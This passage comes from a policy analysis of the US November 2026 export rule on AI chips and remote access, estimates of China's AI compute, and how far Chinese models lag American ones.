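Meanwhile, it had become unclear how much of the older law still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the list of countries in the October 2023 controls with a worldwide licence requirement. If BIS ignored the new wording, and the old wording was no longer in the code, nothing clearly required a seller to get a licence before supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Crowell & Moring (2026), also a law firm, traces this ambiguity to the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS took more than a year to resolve it, confirming on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement, one of its central controls on China, remained in force wherever such a subsidiary was located.

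In July Warren used a legal power to demand information about what she called a failure to enforce the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). By August the trade press was describing a new draft, which Tom's Hardware called a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in the headline of *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

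The delay was harmful under either logic, because Chinese companies went on renting advanced chips abroad and governments planning data centers had to guess what Washington would allow. Under the January 2025 rule, for example, Malaysia could expect a national cap. Four months later there was no cap and most buyers needed no licence, but by the end of 2026 there was a licence requirement again.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

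BIS had a long-standing legal reason for not regulating rented computing. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, an export happens when goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country, and a customer who rents a server receives the results of a calculation but not the server itself.

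BIS took a similar view of software. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its servers without exporting it, so long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The opinion was a sensible answer to a fairly routine question in 2009, before the AI boom. By 2025 it meant that a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could rent thousands of them in Malaysia, and an American supplier could build a business on that demand without breaking the law.

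The November 2026 rule works around the opinion without cancelling it. BIS still doesn't treat the rental as an export. Instead, the rule requires a licence to export a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the person doing so knows that the chip will serve a large Chinese customer. "Transfer" here includes a change in what an item is used for. A data center in Johor that bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer has therefore made a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely upending it.

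The new control doesn't apply to a chip installed in Virginia, because that chip has never been exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer gets the same computing power from Virginia as from Johor. Someone worried mainly about where the chips are may not mind, since American officials can inspect a building in Virginia and cut off its customers.

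Congress may settle the matter by statute. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export-control law, but the bill had not become law by early December.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main provisions are two separate licence requirements, which press accounts have tended to confuse. The summary above Johnson's article describes limits on chip sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations", but those sales already needed a licence. The new control covers data centers in any foreign country if they serve companies from those nations. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, a technology newsletter, treats the two requirements as one by describing licences "for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries".

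Under the requirement aimed at renting, a company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also binds anyone who later holds the chip, even if they took no part in the original sale. Building the chip into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS doesn't apply its usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content in this case.

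The other requirement covers deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's summary that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later calls the risk "unacceptable". The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

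The text refers throughout to "SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models", using the wording for AI that Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, prescribes. The controls apply to chips of the H100's class, which date from 2022, and are not limited to systems more intelligent than people.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials at the Treasury and on the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The White House may have lost patience with the bureau, or the bureau may have wanted people to know whose idea the rule was.

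### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. For newer chips the number is lower, at about 333 B200s or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a data center would exceed the threshold with its third rack.

That is too little computing power to train a frontier model in a useful time. At full theoretical speed, 758 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than two years. They could run about 58 copies of a trillion-weight model, which is enough for a medium-sized business but not for a national chatbot. The threshold is therefore low enough to limit deployment as well, although the rule's summary mentions only the training of advanced models. If the 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance has used in Malaysia are B200s, they exceed the threshold more than a hundredfold.

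BIS anticipated that operators might split a large customer between buildings, so the limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Splitting a training run across unconnected sites is impractical because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each copy needs only a few chips and runs independently. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of 50 unrelated data centers would have 35,000 of them, enough to run about 2,700 copies of a trillion-weight model, and apparently no single site would have crossed the threshold. Fifty separate contracts would be inconvenient to arrange and hard to hide, but the example suggests that the rule is better at stopping training than deployment.

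It is also unclear whose use counts towards the 12 million. In the rule's introduction, BIS refers in one place to computing supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could serve ten Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each. If it applies to all customers together, two such tenants would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address both the threshold and the method of adding up use in their public comments.

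### A licence is not a ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The line is not very straight. A Chinese company that applies to buy Blackwell chips faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian data center that applies to rent it the same chips gets case-by-case review. Officials could approve many such applications or almost none without changing a word of the rule. (For the weaker H200, shipments to China itself have had case-by-case review since January.)

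"Commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a customer, are also completely exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and reasons that such systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable for the software itself, but recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a company could rent 10,000 chips for one purpose and use some of them for the other. To police the exemption, a data center would have to know what its tenants are running, which many customers pay to keep private. The exemption would be especially hard to police for ByteDance, whose main product is a recommender system and which also develops language models.

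Data centers that served large Chinese customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips that are already in Johor, but it can restrict exports of the newer ones that data center owners will want within a few years.

Whether BIS can treat those earlier arrangements as violations is less certain. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of existing data centers with Chinese users. Their owners have an obvious defence, since BIS itself said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was outside its rules.

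### Licences for five countries

The five-country requirement exempts chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Stan says American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster specifies that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore depends on its supplier to file the reports. The exemption doesn't cover the control on renting, so the same company still needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

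The Warsaw company that wanted 20,000 H100s can now buy them without a licence. A Malaysian-owned company placing the same order for a site in Johor needs a licence, but an American-owned company also in Johor doesn't, provided the seller reports the delivery. Any of the three would need a licence to rent 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese developer.

This exemption favours American companies differently from the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let them build almost anywhere if they met strict security standards and stayed within a 7 percent ceiling for each country. The exemption has no such ceiling and is harder to defend on security grounds. BIS cites the risk that chips will be diverted in Malaysia. An American owner is easier to punish if that happens, but a thief or a dishonest employee can steal a server from an American-owned building too.

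BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, or sanctions on the companies involved. For an exporting economy like Malaysia's, import restrictions could hurt more than losing the chips.

A less noticed part of the November rule makes it harder for manufacturers and packagers to show that a processor is not a restricted AI chip. Since early 2025, BIS has presumed that any advanced processor made for an unapproved designer is restricted unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer, or its parent, is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having them made abroad under another name. As Stan describes the change, however, it also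 affects designers in the five newly licensed countries. A Singaporean start-up may now find it harder to get its own AI processor manufactured, and has a new reason to want suppliers outside American control.

### What went and what stayed

The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removes the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions, and 4E091, the control on the weights of the largest closed models. BIS kept one exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies ship controlled items to factories abroad for production.

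BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, the licence requirement for Malaysia would not cover chips shipped there directly from Taiwan. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept these two parts while repealing the rest. The Trump administration thus rejected Biden's plan to require licences worldwide but kept the legal claim that made the plan possible.

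| Matter | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | November 2026 rule | Logic the new provision serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where top chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | Countries licensed since 2023, plus five more | Export for most of the world, denial for the five |
| Cap on each country | 49,900 H100s over three years for the middle group | None | Export |
| Favoured buyers | Companies from the US and 18 allies | In the five countries, US-owned companies | Export, for American cloud companies |
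| Conditions on large American cloud companies | Security standards and ceilings on computing abroad | In the five countries, reports by the seller | Export |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Validated companies could rent out chips for inference but not for training the largest models | Licence above 758 H100s, outside the US | Denial |
| Recommender systems | No special treatment | Exempt from the control on renting | Export |
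| Model weights | Licence for the largest closed models | No control | Export |
| Chips made for foreign designers | Left to a separate rule | Fewer ways to avoid the strictest category | Denial |
| Jurisdiction over chips made abroad | Worldwide | Worldwide | Denial |
| Start | Four months to comply | Immediate, with 90 days for existing data centers | Denial |

The January 2025 and November 2026 rules were both interim final rules, which take effect before BIS has considered public comments. The January 2025 rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). This delay gave the rule's opponents time to have it stopped. The November 2026 rule applied immediately to new shipments, with a 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit.

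The AI diffusion rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises it, offered access to the best American chips and models to buyers willing to accept safety and security measures. The new rule drops most of that bargain. It sorts buyers mainly by nationality and lets most of them buy as much as they like. Because it also goes much further than the old rule in controlling rented computing, "cut-down AI diffusion rule" is a poor description of it.

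Conditional sharing remains mostly as an option that officials could use. When a Malaysian company applies for a licence, they can ask for guards, customer lists or the removal of Huawei equipment before they agree. This would mean negotiating deal by deal, which Biden's officials had found too slow when they drew up the AI Diffusion Rule, though it would be easier to manage with five countries than with a hundred.

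The rule also allows the two logics to be applied by customer, so a sale in Thailand can count as export promotion while a Chinese tenant in the same building is subject to denial. This requires knowing who the tenant is. BIS requires data centers, factories and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, although the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese founder may therefore avoid the licence requirement by moving the whole company to Singapore, which is presumably why BIS wants to know about ownership.

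### Early reactions

Supporters of denial welcomed the rule but did not consider the matter finished. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" and said it closes loopholes that China had exploited for years.

Suppliers reacted by stopping deliveries. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in South Korea's Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers there that they couldn't ship machines already on order. Data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

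A general halt goes further than the rule, which allows shipments to American-owned companies without a license and to anyone else with one. Suppliers may resume shipping once they know how BIS handles license applications. Until then, the halt also burdens Malaysian or Thai companies that have no Chinese customers, the kind of buyer that the policy of exporting American technology is meant to win.

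Parekh disputes Washington's account, arguing that Nvidia's route to Chinese customers through Malaysia was legal by design and part of a system that the US government chose for good reasons. The legal history supports him on the first point, at least for rented chips. It doesn't cover the diversion of chips themselves, which officials suspect in the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed. His claim about good reasons is more debatable, because the 2009 opinion interpreted the word "export", and BIS could hardly have weighed the benefits of letting Chinese developers train frontier models in Johor.

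SemiAnalysis, which has pressed officials for years to take smuggling seriously, had mixed feelings before the rule came out. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) said they strongly believed in some restrictions but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. They also doubted that politicians were thinking through the consequences.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing data centers. BIS could still raise the threshold or explain how to count towards it, but a bank that has to decide on a loan before then can't assume it will do either.

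## Do the controls hold back Chinese AI?

Chinese AI companies are short of chips, in large part because of the controls. The effect of the shortage on their models is less clear. Dan Wang writes in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that American companies have roughly seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, but that American models lead by only six to nine months.

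Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that one H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of a single H100. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it makes Chinese chips look better than they are in practice.

Apart from the chips that BIS has let Nvidia sell to China, Chinese companies get compute by buying Chinese chips, buying smuggled chips, or renting chips in other countries.

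### Chips made in China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch based its estimate on the memory Huawei could get from each possible supplier, and the total matches the shipments Huawei reportedly expects. Those chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would provide as much as 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same work, puts the difference at roughly 25 times.

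Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much slower. The Ascend 950, its best chip of 2026, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the four-year-old H100. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does.

Huawei could compensate with bigger pieces of silicon, but flaws fall at random across a wafer, so a bigger piece is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of working pieces is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the area in square centimetres. If D is 0.2, 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre pieces work, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei used roughly these sizes in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and in the 950, respectively. Epoch thinks Huawei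 probably shrank the pieces to get more working ones from each wafer.

Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. At the start of the year, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, did not produce enough high-bandwidth memory to supply hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei therefore seems to have designed the 950PR, which makes up half of its expected output, to use a slower but more plentiful type of memory.

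Many of the other chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown of the 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch estimates that the leftover Samsung memory, plus memory smuggled in 2025, is enough to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which will use up the stockpile. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The December 2024 control on this memory will therefore take about two years to reach its full effect.

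Other estimates are lower. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's figure. The estimates may differ because the two groups count different amounts of foreign and lower-grade memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch's count of Huawei's chips, that could be true only if Nvidia's output grew severalfold in a year.

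Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, so in September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them worldwide, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

Another Epoch study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, measured the cooling equipment on each building, and worked out how much heat the machines inside could give off. They identified which buildings were running from blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour. They then assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

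Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate and eight times the top of the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a running record of the site, projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

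### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher, because smuggled chips go unreported. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an article from early December, puts the value of such chips at $10 billion and says that the Chinese military has some of them. Neither figure is official, but if they are roughly right, smugglers have moved about the amount that Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

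Known smuggling cases are smaller. Fortune, which published Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026), has also covered a $2.5 billion China smuggling scandal connected with the server maker Supermicro. Such cases give at best a minimum for the total trade, since investigators find only part of it and some accusations fail.

The best-known allegations, which remain unproven, concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was an Nvidia customer. US officials suspect that chips it bought went on to China, and its chief executive has been accused of being a Chinese spy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In his prepared remarks, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed's chief executive was an intelligence asset, and that the US government had never given him a briefing to warn him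 about her.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, when BIS began requiring a licence for remote access, Chinese companies could usually rent chips legally that they couldn't buy. In March 2026, Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was getting Blackwell chips this way through a Malaysia-based company. The America First Policy Institute puts the number of chips at 36,000. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly also used GB300s remotely in countries including Thailand, Malaysia and Japan, according to Asia Times' *US-China economic rivalry transforming into a battle for leverage*.

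A national total is hard to find because data centers rarely publish lists of their tenants, but ByteDance's plan to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia suggests the scale.

All these figures are easier to compare in H100-equivalents. Suppose that every Nvidia chip involved is a B300, which costs about $40,000, counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and draws about two kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. The figures then come out like this:

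| Source of compute | Estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 113,000 chips | 81,000 |
| Diverted Nvidia chips, by value | $10 billion | 625,000 |
| Diverted Nvidia chips, by power | 1.5 gigawatts | 1.9 million |
| Blackwells that ByteDance has used in Malaysia | 36,000 chips | 90,000 |
| ByteDance's planned leases in Malaysia | 628 megawatts | 785,000 |

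Smugglers must have moved many older chips, which do less computing for the same electricity. If all the diverted chips were H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.1 million chips. Some of the $10 billion may have paid for the rest of the server, and the leased megawatts may include power for ordinary computing.

Even so, the diverted chips could well match everything Huawei makes in 2026, though they arrived over several years. A single ByteDance rental was slightly bigger than one of the largest AI data centers in China. Nvidia also still led the ordinary Chinese market in 2025, with 55 percent of AI servers against 41 percent for all Chinese chipmakers combined, according to IDC figures in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. So the controls on Chinese chipmaking seem to have worked fairly well, but large numbers of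 chips got past the controls on buying, and there were barely any controls on renting until November 2026.

Overall, China still has much less compute than the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, somewhat above Wang's seven to one. A shortage of data centers does not explain the gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to one. They also warn that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the difference between seven and nine to one is well within the uncertainty.

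### What followed DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 came out (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). R1 was a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek reportedly had plenty of Nvidia chips, though many commentators took its release as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

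But Chinese labs kept releasing strong models after R1. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. CAISI also found that it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. By June another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, and in July Moonshot passed it with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

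A better test of the controls is whether Chinese companies can train models like these on Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines whether DeepSeek did so with V4, and whether Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as it claims. Meituan's claim is plausible in terms of raw speed. If the chips were 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days at full theoretical speed.

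Keeping 50,000 chips working together and supplied with data is difficult and depends heavily on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy. It predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, and will use Chinese ones at extra cost when they can't.

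### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

The most careful public measurement in 2026 of the gap between US and Chinese AI covers only cyber capabilities. The British and American testing institutes published it, as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Kimi K3 came out.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The score includes partial progress, such as making the program crash. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

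In the other test, each model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and its builders had deliberately left a route in.

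The testers compared K3 with American models whose safeguards they had switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The American results therefore measure what those models can do, not what an attacker could easily get from them. K3 attempted the attacks without the testers having to switch anything off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, which makes it less certain.

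Steps can be converted into months only roughly. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, but none could finish it. Four months later, K3 completed just over half of a similar test on average and finished it once. If the two tests were about equally hard, K3 was a few months behind at this kind of work.

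K3 did much better on some general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, may account for the unevenness. A model trained this way can only copy what those outputs contain, and public American models often refuse to write attacks. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into office work and programming.

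Another result from the same month comes from UK AISI, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, says AISI found that the cyber gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so this is close to a comparison between the US and China, but it leaves out any better models that Chinese companies keep private.

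### Why the gap proves so little

Egan cites research that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. Amodei guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves fourfold a year, which would halve it every six months. At these rates, if compute were all that mattered, a country with a seventh to a ninth of its rival's compute would need between 17 and 25 months to reach the same capability, but Chinese models take six to nine months. That lag would correspond to a compute gap of about two or three times.

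So either something is making up for most of the shortage or national chip totals are a bad guide to training, and probably both are true. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing developers. A Chinese company can put a larger share of its chips into one big training run. It can also train on its best rented chips and run its finished models on Huawei's.

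Chinese developers also benefit from copying American models. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, a practice known as distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation wasn't the only explanation for the narrowing gap, and her article gives as much weight to Chinese developers becoming more efficient. Anthropic, which sells models that others could distil, wants Washington to act against distillation and tighten the chip controls. Its argument makes sense on its own terms, because Chinese developers who can buy access to an American model's answers get some of the benefit of its training compute without owning the chips. But this also means that a small gap may result from weak protection for models rather than weak chip controls.

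Chinese developers' efficiency gains are harder to count as evidence for either side. With more chips, the developers might have found fewer shortcuts, in which case the controls gave them a reason to do research that will still be useful when they have more. Or they might have found the same shortcuts and used them on bigger models. The second seems more likely for both imitators and leaders, since American companies with plenty of chips also work hard on efficiency.

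The delay between a control and its effects makes the evidence even harder to interpret. A chip that a Chinese company bought in 2023 still works in 2026, and Huawei is still building chips with memory it stockpiled in 2024. Any model also reflects the chips its developer had several months before release. Kimi K3 is therefore evidence about the controls of 2024 and 2025, but not about the remote-access rule. Asia Times reports that less than a week after Moonshot released a new model, a White House official accused the company over its use of an Nvidia product. If Moonshot trained K3 on chips it should not have had, the model is evidence of poor enforcement, and its quality is little guide to what China can do under controls that work.

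A large gap between American and Chinese models wouldn't prove that the controls work either. Wang points out that American companies earn far more revenue and attract many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones. Some of those researchers come for the compute, so the controls may be part of the reason, but others come for the salaries. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from the export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap does widen in 2027, supporters of each policy will be able to cite it as evidence for their side.

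The reported lag has also changed little. In early 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 seven to ten months behind. R1 was about four months behind o1, and Wang's range for late 2026 is six to nine months. The lag could have stayed this steady because the controls had no effect, or because they kept China from catching up. I think the compute figures favour the second explanation, but we can't tell from them how large the effect was.

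### Training and serving

The shortage affects the training of models and the running of them in different ways.

China has enough compute to train very large models. Horinger alone could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about a week at full theoretical speed, or roughly three weeks if its chips sit idle two thirds of the time. With the same idle time, a run ten times larger would take Horinger about seven months, while Colossus 2 could do it in about two weeks. A Chinese developer can therefore build one large model at a time, while an American developer can try again after an idea fails.

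This matters because research takes many experiments that never become products. Parrack argues that extra compute already lets labs run more experiments in parallel, and will also give them more automated researchers as models take over more of the work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats AI improving itself as central to the debate over controls. If that happens, a shortage that sets China back six months today could set it back further each year. The steady lag since early 2025 suggests this hasn't happened yet.

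Running models for many users puts more strain on memory. At one byte per weight, a copy of Kimi K3 fills the memory of about 22 Huawei 910Cs, so the 105,000 at Horinger could hold about 4,800 copies. Memory speed matters too, and Huawei trails Nvidia by less there than in arithmetic. On Epoch's figures, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 can together read about 3.9 million terabytes a second. Nvidia's could read about 47 million, or 12 times as much, if they were all B300s, but some are newer, which makes the gap wider. In arithmetic, Nvidia's total is about 25 times Huawei's.

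Huawei's chips are thus better suited to running models than to training them, and Chinese companies do serve many people. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But most chatbot conversations are short and need little compute. AI agents that work for hours need far more per user, so I expect the shortage to affect them first. Semafor reports that Chinese executives already say the restrictions are stifling AI development, although executives asking for chips have a reason to say so.

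Beijing may also care more about serving models than about reaching the frontier. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, a shortage of chips to run AI in factories and offices is a serious problem for them, and matters much more than a model arriving six months late.

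The controls limit the use of Chinese open-weight models much less outside China, because the models also run on Nvidia hardware. Bresnick argues that data centers full of American chips are helping Chinese models spread. Denying chips to China can leave Chinese developers unable to serve users worldwide themselves, but data centers owned by others can still run their models.

### What data would settle it

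The most useful missing figure is how much compute Chinese companies use, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an open database that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips are. Customs records don't show who rents a chip after it arrives, and they miss smuggled chips unless someone declared them somewhere. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless data centers have to identify their customers. The November 2026 rule requires some of these customer checks, so better figures may exist by late 2027, at least inside the government.

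Developers could help by publishing how much compute they used to train each model and which chips they used. That would show whether a Chinese model was trained on Huawei's hardware, old Nvidia stock or a rented cluster in Johor. It would not show how much the developer had learned from American models. For that, the American companies would have to share their records of suspicious use.

Rental prices would also be useful evidence, and harder to misrepresent. If the controls are limiting supply, an hour on an H100 should cost more in China than in Malaysia, after adjusting for electricity and taxes. A large, lasting difference would mean that Chinese buyers can't get enough chips by any route. Similar prices would mean that smuggling and renting were making up the shortfall, whatever the official counts of Chinese compute.

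None of this evidence shows how Chinese AI would have developed without controls, but the remote-access rule may allow a similar comparison. Data centers with large Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and some Chinese developers rely on rented chips much more than others. If a lack of compute is holding Chinese models back, the heavy renters should fall behind the rest by late 2027, once models trained after the deadline come out. A crackdown on distillation would affect both groups, so it couldn't easily explain the difference. Researchers would first need to check whether the heavy renters had replaced the lost compute with licensed or smuggled chips, which would invalidate the test.

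## Does selling chips to China keep it dependent or help it catch up?

Supporters of selling China good American AI chips, though not the best ones, expect Chinese companies to buy them instead of Huawei's, which would reduce Huawei's revenue and keep China dependent on Nvidia. Opponents expect Chinese companies to buy them in addition to Huawei's, which would give China more compute.

The two sides disagree about the displacement rate, which is how much Chinese-made compute goes unsold for each unit of American compute sold to China. If the rate is one, selling China 100,000 H200s leaves its total compute unchanged, and Huawei loses sales equivalent to 100,000 H100s. If the rate is zero, China's total rises by the full amount and Huawei loses no sales. The rate can also change over time. A sale that displaces no Huawei chips this year could still slow Huawei later if programmers stay with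 Nvidia's software or investors expect a smaller market for Chinese chips.

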